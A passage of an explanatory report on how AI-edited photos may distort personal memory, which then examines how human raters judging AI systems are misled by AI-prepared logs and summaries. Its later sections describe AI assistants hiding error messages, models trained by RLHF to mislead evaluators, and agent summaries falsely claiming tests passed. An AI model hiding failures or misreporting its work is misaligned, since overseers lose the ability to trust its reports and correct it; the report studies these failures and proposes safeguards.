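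Apple's newest phones, the iPhone 18 Pro models, offer a stronger safeguard called Reference Image. If the user turns it on before taking a picture, the phone stores an unalterable version of what the sensor recorded, which anyone can compare with the edited picture in the Photos app. This should settle most disputes about what was in front of the camera. But it is optional, it does nothing for older pictures, and it helps only people who have a reason to check.

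The record of an edit can also be lost when someone shares a picture. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 18 marks up AI edits with “Apple Photos Clean Up” label* reported that, in a test version of iOS 18.1, the label remained when people sent the picture by iMessage or AirDrop but disappeared when they shared it with other apps. Apple may have fixed this since. Even if so, a relative who receives an edited snapshot is less likely than its owner to have the original, and may not know that one exists.

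### Forgetting the edit, or editing towards a feeling

Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine someone who uses AI to make a photograph more cheerful, returns to it later without recalling the edit, and comes to remember the event as the edited picture shows it. Requarth expects the same to happen with videos that people make of themselves. People can reject what a video shows while they remember making it, but they may forget making it before they forget the scene.

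This is a reasonable extension of source monitoring theory, but the MIT experiment did not test it, because participants saw other people's pictures and answered questions minutes later. In a second imagined case, an automatic filter removes bystanders from a picture without keeping the original. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that Google Photos already has such a feature, but their claim does not match Google's current description of how the app saves edits.

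*I'm happy even though it's not real*, by Yufeng Wu and three colleagues in Sydney, is about why people edit their own photographs. Wu's team argues that people often edit a picture to match how an event felt, which the team calls "felt memory". On this view, sorting the results into true and false memories misses the purpose of the editing.

The researchers asked 12 people in Australia, aged 24 to 56, to bring meaningful photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier. Participants edited them by typing instructions to Flux.1 Kontext, an image-editing model. For each picture, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to change anything to reflect how they had felt, to share the memory with others, to display the picture at home, or to match their memory better. Participants rated the results and then discussed them in an interview. The model failed to carry out 16 of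 their 133 requests.

Nine of the 12 participants treated the people in a picture as fixed and the surroundings as open to change. They accepted added sunshine, tidier backgrounds and wider views, but most disliked altered faces. One said that changing a face was like "looking at another person". Several Asian participants objected when the model gave them a broad, white-toothed smile. Six people accepted changes to clothes and gestures if the result looked natural.

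Participants rated each edit's realism from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as realistic as the original. Edits to surroundings averaged 4.16 and edits to faces 2.80. So people found many of the altered scenes more realistic than the originals, presumably because they were comparing the edits with their memories as well as with the original photos.

The objection to altered faces may not last. Participants asked to change faces in 16 of the 133 requests, and two were pleased when the new expression resembled their own. Google's tool draws on other pictures of the same person, so it may produce fewer smiles that look like someone else's. If people refuse face edits mainly because the results look wrong, they will accept more of them as the tools improve.

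One participant shows why Wu's team is wary of a true-or-false test. She remembered an unbearably hot day, but the photograph looked overcast, so she added sunshine to it. A researcher who asked "Was it sunny?" might count her "yes" as a false memory, even though she was right about the heat. The objection is fair against a question that crude, but a better test would ask about the sky and the temperature separately, since someone can remember the heat correctly and still misremember the sky.

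The study is weaker evidence that people usually edit towards a feeling, because the researchers prompted them to do so in two of the four questions. Even when asked about matching the picture to memory, participants skipped 15 of 36 opportunities, usually because the picture already matched or the memory was too faint. The researchers classified only 10 of the 133 requests as attempts to match a memory and another 29 as attempts to strengthen a mood. Many of the rest had more ordinary aims, such as improving someone's appearance or removing clutter.

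The two positions are compatible because one concerns why people edit and the other what they remember later. Someone can add sunshine to a photo for a good reason and still remember a blue sky ten years later. Wu's team did not test memory and calls for long-term studies of whether edited photographs enhance, alter or replace what people remember.

### Distortions that people noticed

Participants in the Sydney study were already worried about their memories. One asked the model to remove a crowd from the background of a picture, but it also removed the pier she recognised the place by, and for a moment she was unsure which of two locations she was looking at. Seven of the 12 participants noticed some loss of this kind. Losing a detail that helps someone remember correctly is a different risk from being shown something false, as in the balloon experiments.

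The same participant had once swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and in the study she replaced the friend's hat with her own. She later said that if the edited picture stayed on her phone, she might forget "the little story about swapping hats". Eight people were concerned about their memories changing, and one felt that hers already had.

Other changes seemed to escape notice. One participant widened a picture of a fishing trip to show the whole boat, and valued the result because she might otherwise forget what the boat looked like. But the model generated the parts outside the original frame without any record of how they looked. If she relies on the picture in ten years, she may describe those parts of the boat incorrectly.

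Another participant asked for an edit to tidy up messy "Happy Birthday" balloons. The model misspelled the words, but she said the edited version was closer to what she had seen when she first opened the door. She may well have been right, but nobody had recorded what she remembered before she saw the edit, so we can't tell from the interview whether it matched her memory or had begun to shape it.

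Editing also seemed to help people remember. All 12 participants noticed new details or thought of related events while they worked on their pictures, and some described it as reliving the occasion. The researchers could not check these recollections. Some may have been accurate, while details the model invented may have prompted others.

### What changes outside the laboratory

The experiments produced false memories and beliefs under particular conditions, only some of which apply to a photo archive. The table gives the likely effect of each difference.

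| Condition | In the experiments | In a photo archive | Errors about small details | Memories of whole invented events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Researchers usually chose believable changes | Edits usually start from a real occasion | More likely | More likely only for ordinary scenes |
| Trust in the source | Researchers or relatives seemed to vouch for the material | The picture sits in the person's own album | More likely | Mainly stronger belief |
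| Effort to recall | Often repeated interviews and guided imagery | Usually little | Little difference | Much less likely |
| Repeated viewing | A few viewings, or a week with a booklet | Anything from none to hundreds | More likely | Unclear |
| Elapsed time | Minutes to weeks | Often years | More likely | Stronger belief, unclear for memory |
| Who made the edit | Researchers, in secret | Often the owner | Less likely at first | Much less likely at first |

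Whether an edit changes a detail or invents a whole event depends on who is looking at the photograph. If a cousin who missed a wedding is pasted into a picture of it, the edit only adds a guest for the bride, but it shows the cousin at an event they never attended.

**Plausibility.** An edited snapshot has a real setting, real companions and usually the right date, so little contradicts a false detail in it. People should be worst at catching changes they consider harmless, such as changes to scenery. In the MIT experiment, however, edits to people in still pictures caused the largest increase in wrong answers. But those participants were looking at strangers, whereas participants in Sydney immediately noticed that a smile wasn't their own. In family pictures, changes to familiar faces should mislead people less than changes to backgrounds and bystanders.

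Sora users' accounts of invented events fit Loftus's point that people easily reject implausible scenes. A video of Andrew Deutsch climbing Mount Rushmore caused only brief confusion, while a roughly accurate version of her own apartment unsettled Elena Piech most. Piech also told Requarth that she could sense the layout of a futuristic city from one of her videos as if she had stood in it, though she knew it did not exist. A scene can therefore feel spatially real without misleading anyone about the past. An invented evening at home is more worrying because nothing about it would seem impossible.

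People have good reason to trust their own albums, since most of the pictures show things that happened. Someone who has forgotten an edit is in much the same position as the students who trusted the doctored gambling video over their own hazy impressions. Wider knowledge of AI editing may make people more sceptical, but they still wouldn't know which of 20,000 pictures to doubt. Research on disclosure suggests that a specific record of the edit would help more, if they thought to open it.

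Trust in the photos should affect belief more than memory. Someone who finds an edited picture of themselves at a party may conclude that they were there and stop thinking about it, which would leave them with a false belief but no false memory.

For invented events, the biggest difference between the experiments and a personal archive is the effort to recall. In the first balloon experiment, false memories appeared only after people had tried to remember the ride. By strict counts, even procedures that require this effort produce false memories in only about 10 to 20 percent of people, so an archive that people merely scroll through should produce far fewer. But people in the road-sign and MIT experiments misremembered details without any such effort.

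Some uses of an archive come closer to the laboratory procedure. Families tell stories over old pictures, and a parent may encourage a child to remember a trip. Writing an editing instruction can also require people to imagine the scene, as guided imagery does. Eight of the Sydney participants suggested editing photographs to help people with memory difficulties. A carer who shows someone an edited picture and asks what else they remember would be combining false material with encouragement to recall, so such sessions should start from unaltered pictures.

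**Repeated viewing.** When Loftus was in high school, her family's house burned down and a magazine published photographs of the fire. She told Requarth that she has looked at them many times since and now remembers only what they show. If edited pictures work the same way, people who view them repeatedly should gradually come to remember only what the edit left in.

Repeatedly viewing an edited photo could make a false memory of a wholly invented event more or less likely. Repetition makes the scene easier to picture, and people can mistake that ease for a sign that they experienced it. But it also makes the photo more familiar, and someone who recognises "the photo from the hallway" has a good explanation for the image in their head. Loftus, for example, knows that the image in her head came from a magazine. Requarth's prediction that repeated viewing would strengthen false memories draws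 on research about repeated claims and on implantation studies with several sessions. Participants in the implantation studies were also trying to remember the events, so those studies do not isolate the effect of viewing.

**Elapsed time.** Memory of both the event and the edit fades with time. An altered photograph should mislead people most if they see it long after the event and are then asked about what happened, as with the misleading questions in the 1978 road-sign research. People also become less able to reject a false detail by thinking "I would remember that", since it is normal to forget an ordinary dinner from ten years ago.

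After ten years, many people will have no mental image of the dinner and will answer questions about it by looking at the picture, so false memories won't necessarily keep growing more vivid. The safest prediction is that false beliefs will increase with time. Whether false memories also increase depends on whether people imagine the scene as well as look at the picture.

In the experiments, researchers altered the pictures, but the owner of a personal archive often makes the edits and knows exactly what changed. That knowledge should protect owners well against false memories at first, though the results of *The AI Memory Gap* give some reason to expect the protection to fade. Owners should also forget a suggested edit they accepted with a quick tap more easily than a repair they spent an hour on.

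Relatives who see the picture later won't remember the edit because they never knew about it. In one of Requarth's examples, Deutsch made a Sora video of himself and Piech riding jet skis on the East River. Piech knew it was fake, but said it "does feel like—oh yeah, we hung out", although the feeling was brief. She also considered making videos of herself with her partner, who was away for two months, but decided against it because her partner wouldn't share the resulting "memories". An unlabelled picture could have a stronger effect on people who don't know it was edited, especially children who were too young to remember the original occasion.

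### An uncle missing from a holiday photograph

Suppose Anna has a photograph of her family at a restaurant on holiday. Her uncle Paul is at the end of the table, blurred and half out of the frame, so she erases him in Google Photos, and the app fills the space with wall. Eight years later, someone asks her who went on the trip.

Anna will probably still say that Paul went on the trip. She spent a week with him, he appears in other pictures, and one photograph without him proves little, since he could have been holding the camera. She is more likely to be wrong about that dinner. If she has forgotten the edit, she may see that Paul isn't at the table and conclude that he stayed at the hotel.

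That conclusion would be a false belief. It would become a false memory only if she felt that she remembered something untrue, such as a bare wall beside her aunt where Paul had been sitting. If she just no longer remembers that he was there, that is forgetting, and the edit may have contributed by removing the reminder. Counting all three outcomes as false memories in an experiment would exaggerate how often removing someone from a photo creates one.

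Her daughter, who was three at the time, may learn about the dinner only from the picture and what her mother says about it. If the family only ever looks at this one photograph, she could grow up believing that Paul was not there, without remembering the meal at all.

Suppose Paul says he was there and tells a story about the waiter. Anna may treat the photograph as proof that he is mixing up two holidays, and if he is unsure enough, he may give in. His memory was correct, but he no longer has any visible evidence for it. If Anna thought to check, the edit history or the original would quickly settle the matter.

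Adding Paul to a holiday he missed would carry a different risk. The picture could persuade Anna, and perhaps even Paul, that he went, because appearing in a picture is much stronger evidence of where someone was than being missing from one. But to remember the trip, Paul would have to imagine a week of experiences to go with the picture. That should be rare unless relatives kept asking him about it, and he probably has other evidence of where he was.

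### The experiment that nobody has run

To test these predictions, researchers need photographs from participants' own lives, random assignment, and a delay of at least several months. They could recruit people just back from a holiday, ask each for about 40 pictures, and store the originals. Before editing, they would choose one harmless change for each picture, such as removing a bystander or clearing the sky, and write a question about that detail.

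A computer would then randomly assign a quarter of each person's pictures to each of four treatments:

- The participant does not see the picture again until the study ends.
- The participant sees the original again.
- The participant makes the chosen edit and later sees the result.
- The researchers make the edit without saying which pictures they changed, and the participant later sees the result.

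Because the researchers would choose every edit in advance, people's own preferences about what to change could not explain the results. The pictures that nobody sees again would serve as the comparison that the MIT experiment lacked. The researchers could also vary how often people see the edited pictures to test the effect of repetition.

Six months later, and ideally again after two years, participants would answer the questions without seeing the pictures. They would say what they believe happened, whether they remember it or are working it out, and whether they think they know it from the holiday or from a photograph. To address the Sydney researchers' objection, they would also describe how the occasion felt. If clearing the sky in the photos changed people's answers about the weather but not about their enjoyment, both positions would be partly right.

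Such a study need not be very large. Suppose people answer incorrectly for 20% of the originals they see again and 30% of the edited pictures, close to the rates in the MIT experiment. With one picture per person, researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold (p < .05). If everyone supplied ten pictures per treatment, about 30 people would be enough, assuming edits affected everyone equally. But the effect will vary from person to person and some participants will drop out, so 100 would be a more sensible minimum.

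Whole invented events would need a separate and larger experiment, because adding ten false holidays to one person's album would arouse suspicion. If a generated picture of an ordinary evening raised the share of people who remember it from 1% to 5%, researchers would need about 280 people in each group to detect the effect. They would also have to compare people who only look at the picture with people who try to recall the evening as well, because the effort to recall is the condition most often missing when people look through an archive.

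Both experiments would involve deceiving people about their own lives for months, and some false memories persist after people learn that an image was fake. The researchers would therefore have to keep to trivial details and uneventful evenings, get consent in advance for hidden edits, and return every original with a list of the changes.

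## What the evidence predicts for human raters who work from AI-prepared records

Human raters judge what AI systems produce or do, and their judgments may become training data. They may base those judgments on an AI-prepared record, which is a summary, log, transcript or image that an AI system has made or altered. Anna could settle the question about her uncle by opening the original photograph, but raters often have no comparable original to check.

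How a wrong record misleads raters depends on what they already know. If they never saw the event, they have no memory of it to distort, but they lack evidence. If they watched the event and then read an AI's account of it, they are in much the same position as participants in a misinformation study. A record can also misstate a rater's own earlier judgment, and people often fail to notice.

### Raters who have only the record

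Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant to install some software, reads a clean log the next morning and gives the assistant a thumbs-up. If the assistant hid an error message, the developer now falsely believes that the installation ran without errors. A better memory wouldn't have helped, because the developer never saw the installation.

Such ratings matter because companies train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then pushes the AI system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

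*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this process when raters see only part of what the system did. Raters can't see a run's true value, G, so they estimate it by averaging the values of the possible runs that could have produced the record, weighted by how likely they think each one is. RLHF trains the system to raise this estimate, G_obs, instead of G. The overestimation error of a run is max(0, G_obs − G), the amount by which raters overrate it. The underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs).

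For example, let a successful run be worth 1 and a failed run 0, and suppose raters think a clean log means an 80% chance of success. They value every run with a clean log at

G_obs = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

Raters give a run with a clean log 0.8, which is 0.8 too high if the run failed and 0.2 too low if it succeeded. If the log shows an error, they correctly give the run 0.

The raters' 80% estimate may be accurate at first. Suppose the assistant succeeds in 40 of 80 runs and hides the error in 10 of the 40 failures. Raters then see 50 clean logs, of which 40 (80%) come from successes. But a hidden failure is rated 0.8 and a visible one 0, so training favours hiding. Once the assistant hides all 40 failures, only half of the clean logs come from successes. Raters who haven't noticed the change still give each clean log 0.8, so the assistant's average rating rises from 0.5 to 0.8 although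 it succeeds no more often.

Lang and colleagues assume that raters are somewhat inconsistent. In their model, the chance that a rater prefers one run to another is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in G_obs and β measures how reliably they pick the run that looks better. With β = 1, raters would prefer a hidden failure to a visible one about 69% of the time, even though both are worthless.

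They also proved a more general result for when the same events always produce the same record. If the behaviour that looks best to raters is not really the best, it must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the system more than they would if it behaved in the best way, so it scores better. In overjustification, the system does worse work to stop raters from underestimating it, for instance by filling a log with detail that nobody wants.

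The paper's proof concerns idealised raters, and its experiments used a simulated one. With the simulated rater's beliefs built into training, Lang and colleagues found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Even perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs may not be enough to infer their preferences. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to suppress errors, nobody can learn how much people mind the suppression from any number of ratings.

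In a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest a more realistic way to describe those beliefs. In their account, raters judge features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, rather than imagining every possible sequence of events. In a well-known early case, people watching a video rewarded a simulated hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew what the raters believed, they could treat the reward as approval of grasping and not of hovering. The proposal is theoretical and would be hard to use because someone has to find out what the raters believed.

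The theory also leaves out the main kind of record at issue here, the summaries that AI systems write of their own work. Lang and colleagues assume that what raters see depends only on the state of the computer or other environment, and they set aside AI systems that directly tell people how their work went. A system has more ways to affect G_obs through a summary than through a log, because it can describe a failed run as a success.

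### Does training on approval make people worse judges?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long text was right, with the help of a language model's answer and argument. They had the text, but it was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and most people would need far more than three minutes to read it. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

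The evaluators judged outputs from the same models before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

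After training, the models were more convincing but barely more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, and their wrong programs could pass all the tests that the students wrote.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the training had serious flaws. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll inspected the code and reported, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the software had cut the texts so short that the model could not answer about 86% to 88% of the reading questions during training. The reward model was not given the texts, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

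Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the training that used general chatbot preferences, with a newer model and complete texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they agree that optimizing for human approval can give AI systems an incentive to mislead.

The evaluators' error rates are still a valid record of how people judged those outputs, but this criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. Because the reward model judged without the evidence, the experiment is also an accidental example of the problem that Lang's team described. But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues gave their newer model the shortened texts, it learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

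More recent studies have examined people who oversee AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. The experiment did not train the agent on participants' approval, so it supports only the first half of the argument, that people rate work too highly when they can't see its failures.

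Giving raters more information about what an agent did doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking a computer-using agent's work from a list of its steps with summaries in between. Participants missed small errors that had large consequences. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

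Outside experiments, people may check even less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of the reports agents write about their own work, cites interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

### Raters who saw the event and then read an AI's account

Some raters do see what happened. An engineer might watch an agent repair a program, notice that it skipped two tests, and later read in the agent's closing summary that all the tests passed. If the engineer then scores the work from memory, the situation has the same structure as the 1978 road-sign experiment, with the summary in place of the misleading questionnaire.

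The earlier research predicts mistakes about details like the skipped tests, especially if the engineer was only half watching or reads the summary days later, just before scoring. The engineer should also find it difficult to tell whether a remembered detail came from the session or the summary, because both are text on a screen about the same program. But reading a summary is unlikely to make the engineer remember an entire session that never took place.

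The closest real example that researchers have studied comes from police work. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes how a language model can turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer fills in a few missing facts, edits the draft and submits it as the official account. Unlike many raters, the officer was present at the events, but the draft can supply wording and details before the officer has written anything.

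Most studies of these tools measure how good the reports are or how quickly they can be written. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), 24 experts compared 113 pairs of reports and gave the AI-assisted ones higher average ratings on all six measures. Only two of the differences, including the one for coherence (4.05 compared with 3.75), were statistically significant. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reads another study as showing that experienced police managers found AI drafts less accurate and less useful. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of body-camera video, cites a randomised trial in which a drafting tool made no difference to how long reports took. None of these studies tested what officers remembered.

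The best evidence on memory comes from researchers in the laboratory tradition that produced the balloon and gambling experiments. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate written summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors, and then took memory tests. The errors significantly impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

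This study directly tested how an AI-generated report affects memory, but it did not test an officer's memory of an event. The participants had only read about the incident, and written details may be easier to confuse with other written details than with what a person saw and heard. They also read a finished report, whereas an officer edits a draft. Editing could make people more alert to mistakes, or it could make the AI's wording feel like their own.

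A wrong report can mislead people who have seen footage, too. CREST Research's *In the misinformation age remember that your memories might be fake news* describes a study in which people watched body-camera footage of an officer hitting an unarmed civilian with a baton and read the officer's report, which contained many errors. Their answers often matched the report. A person supposedly wrote the report, so the risk doesn't depend on AI.

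Human writers are a poor standard to compare AI drafts with. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* compared interviews with the statements that officers wrote from them, and found 13 statements with information that the witness had never mentioned. The paper suggests that some officers had made source monitoring errors, attributing to one witness something they had learned elsewhere. An AI draft could reduce such errors if it stuck to the recording, or add new ones if it didn't. Researchers would have to compare AI-drafted and officer-written reports with the same footage to find out which happens.

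Writing with an AI system could also affect a witness's memory, as the experiment with the misleading police chatbot suggests. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary use. They showed 28 people a 36-second video of an apparent robbery and had them write a witness statement with GPT-4's help. For 15 of them, the researchers told the chatbot to follow guidelines for interviewing witnesses, so it asked open questions and avoided leading ones. The other 13 used it without special instructions.

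An hour later, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on questions about the video. This is weak evidence on whether the chatbot harmed anyone's memory, because nobody wrote a statement without it. People who used the chatbot without special instructions judged the intruder more harshly (p = .043), but the other three measures of interpretation did not differ, and with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. In the group with the interview guidelines, those who felt they understood the incident more clearly tended to remember it better (correlation of .55). Zhou and colleagues found no such link in the other group.

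There is better evidence that people often accept AI drafts about work they took part in. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants tested generative AI systems for problems and could have another AI system draft their reports. They submitted 150 of 160 drafts without edits. One participant said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports a similar pattern among analysts at a security operations centre. Across 108 cases, the analysts typically kept 96.7% of the AI's draft in their closing report. The average was lower, at 85.5%, because they tended either to accept a draft whole or to reject it and write their own.

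High acceptance may mean that most of the drafts were good, and neither study tested what people remembered weeks later. No published study seems to have tested officers' memory of an incident after they attended it and then edited an AI draft about it, or raters' memory of an agent's work after they read the agent's summary. For both groups, the prediction is based on older misinformation studies and on results from the 432 people who read about a domestic-violence incident.

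### Raters shown a false record of their own choice

A record can also misstate a rater's own earlier choices. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped their earlier choice for another, and they often defend the swapped choice. In the original 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

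Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted this to the kind of work that produces training data for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one in each pair. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and they had to explain their choice. Four of those ten pages showed the response they had rejected.

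Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 91% pass. One participant chose an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The published 95% confidence interval for the miss rate, 86% to 94%, treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each of the 50 people contributed four. Thirty-nine people missed all four swaps, so the 18 objections came from the other 11. Treating each person as a single observation widens the interval to roughly 85% to 97%, which is still a very high miss rate.

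Counting only objections also makes people seem more fooled than they were. Another nine participants did not object to any swap at the time but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterward. Some may have worked it out only when the questions prompted them, while others may have noticed but not thought it worth mentioning.

The explanations people wrote are more informative. Wu had language models classify them without telling the models which swaps people had detected, then checked the results by hand.

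| What the explanation reflected | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

People clearly adopted the swapped response in about a fifth of cases. More often, they gave reasons that fitted their real choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it even while accepting the wrong page. In this report's terms, most of them held at most a false belief about what they had chosen, though nobody asked whether they remembered choosing the swapped response.

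Participants may also not have cared much about many of the choices, because the options were so close. They agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People presumably care more about their moral attitudes, and in experiments on those, participants noticed between a third and half of the swaps. A rater who has thought hard about a clear-cut case should be harder to fool than these results suggest.

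The experiment changed the page that people saw after choosing but left their stored choice alone, so it does not show that choice blindness corrupts training data. Wu argues that someone who notices a swap but doesn't object produces the same corrupted training signal as someone who never notices. This would happen only if a platform saved the swapped response, or asked people to confirm it and used their confirmation. An ordinary platform saves the first click and doesn't ask for a written reason, and many professional platforms keep both responses on the screen.

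In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrong stored labels could affect reward models by training them on data in which a known share of the preferences had been reversed. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses in the smaller model, while the larger model required about 33%. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by less than one percentage point, so developers who looked only at accuracy would probably miss the problem. The damage was much worse when the reversed labels were for close calls.

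False records of raters' past choices would matter most when the raters use them to make further decisions. Suppose an AI system summarises 200 of a rater's past judgments, reports that the rater prefers cautious answers, and asks the rater for a rule for future judgments. If the summary is wrong, the rater may defend it and base the rule on it. The rule would then enter the training process even though every stored label is correct. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices and voting intentions shifted towards choices falsely presented as their own. Nobody has tested this with raters.

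Such a record could be harder to dispute if the rater had help from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, people correctly remembered the source of their ideas 92.4% of the time when they had worked without AI, but only 37.7% of the time when a chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written it up. A rater who wrote up an AI's suggestion as a reason may later have little basis for saying whether the reason was their own or the AI's.

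### Which safeguards fit which problem

Safeguards that protect memory do not help a rater who never saw the event. The table shows how much three precautions are likely to help in each situation.

| Precaution | Rater has only the record | Rater saw the event | Rater sees a record of their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before reading the AI's account | Impossible without another source | Should help a lot | Helps only if someone saves the judgment |
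| Access to the raw record | Essential, but people must use it well | Helps with details the rater checks | Helps if both options are visible |
| A locked first judgment | Preserves any mistake in it | Shows what the AI's account changed | Should settle what the rater chose |

Reading an AI's verdict before forming one's own can pull a rater's judgment toward the AI's, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that people who only check an AI's proposals tend to approve them without much scrutiny, and that people who judge alone get no help. As a compromise, it proposes that experts decide which information matters and the AI only look for that information in the outputs. This protects the rater's standards, but the rater still relies on the AI to find the right passages.

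Judging first has a further advantage for someone who saw the event, because they report what they remember before any wrong detail can interfere with it. They could still absorb errors into their memory from a summary they read later.

Spearing and colleagues tested whether people could guard against errors in the AI-generated police report by actively looking for mistakes or by watching the body-camera footage. Both precautions were largely effective at reducing the errors' effects on memory and perception, although the team described the protection as only partial in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026).

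People who have access to the recording can still miss errors in the text if they don't compare the two closely. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), people edited AI-drafted descriptions of videos for blind viewers. One draft included an instruction to turn a piece of paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. Most editors of another video did restore a conspicuous missing instruction, so a reviewer may catch an obvious gap and still leave a wrong number in place.

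Full checks are expensive, so developers may prefer to check a sample. In the example with clean logs, suppose reviewers fully check a share x of them, always find a hidden failure if there is one, and score it at −c. A hidden failure earns 0.8(1 − x) − cx on average. Admitting a failure earns 0, so hiding it is worse only if c is greater than 0.8(1 − x)/x. If reviewers check one clean log in ten, the penalty must be more than 7.2 times the value of a success. If they check half, it must be more than 0.8 times that value. Occasional checks with mild penalties would therefore still leave an incentive to hide errors.

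*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, because reviewing the outputs afterward does not reliably catch errors. People who supervise live would see the event themselves instead of having only the record. That is usually an improvement, but their judgment would then depend partly on memory, so they would be wise to write it down before reading the agent's summary.

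**Locked first judgments.** *Law and (rec)order*, a paper on body-worn cameras and memory, describes a small study of a similar procedure. Eleven officers wrote statements after a training exercise, then watched their own footage and amended their statements. The amended statements were more accurate, though some errors remained. Keeping both versions would let an investigator see what each officer remembered without help and what came from the video.

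AI drafting can erase the distinction between what an officer reported and what the AI supplied. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated a tool called Draft One that drafts police reports, and found no record of which parts of a report the AI had written and which the officer had added. If an officer later testifies to a detail that appeared in the draft, nobody can check whether the officer reported it first.

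People may resist locking their first answers. According to Anderson and colleagues (2025), some officers want to watch their footage before writing anything because they fear inconsistencies will damage their credibility. Raters whose employers score them on consistency would have the same worry. Locked judgments work best if people can add a correction without penalty and the original stays visible beside it.

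A platform can easily remedy choice blindness by saving the rater's first click, showing both responses whenever it asks for a reason, and keeping AI systems from editing the saved choice. If a rater disputes the summary's account of the choice, anyone can then check the saved click.

A general notice that AI makes mistakes is a weak substitute for any of these precautions. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A disclaimer made no difference, and an advance warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information without significantly reducing the article's influence. Correcting the specific false claims did reduce its influence,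 but this requires knowing which claims are false.
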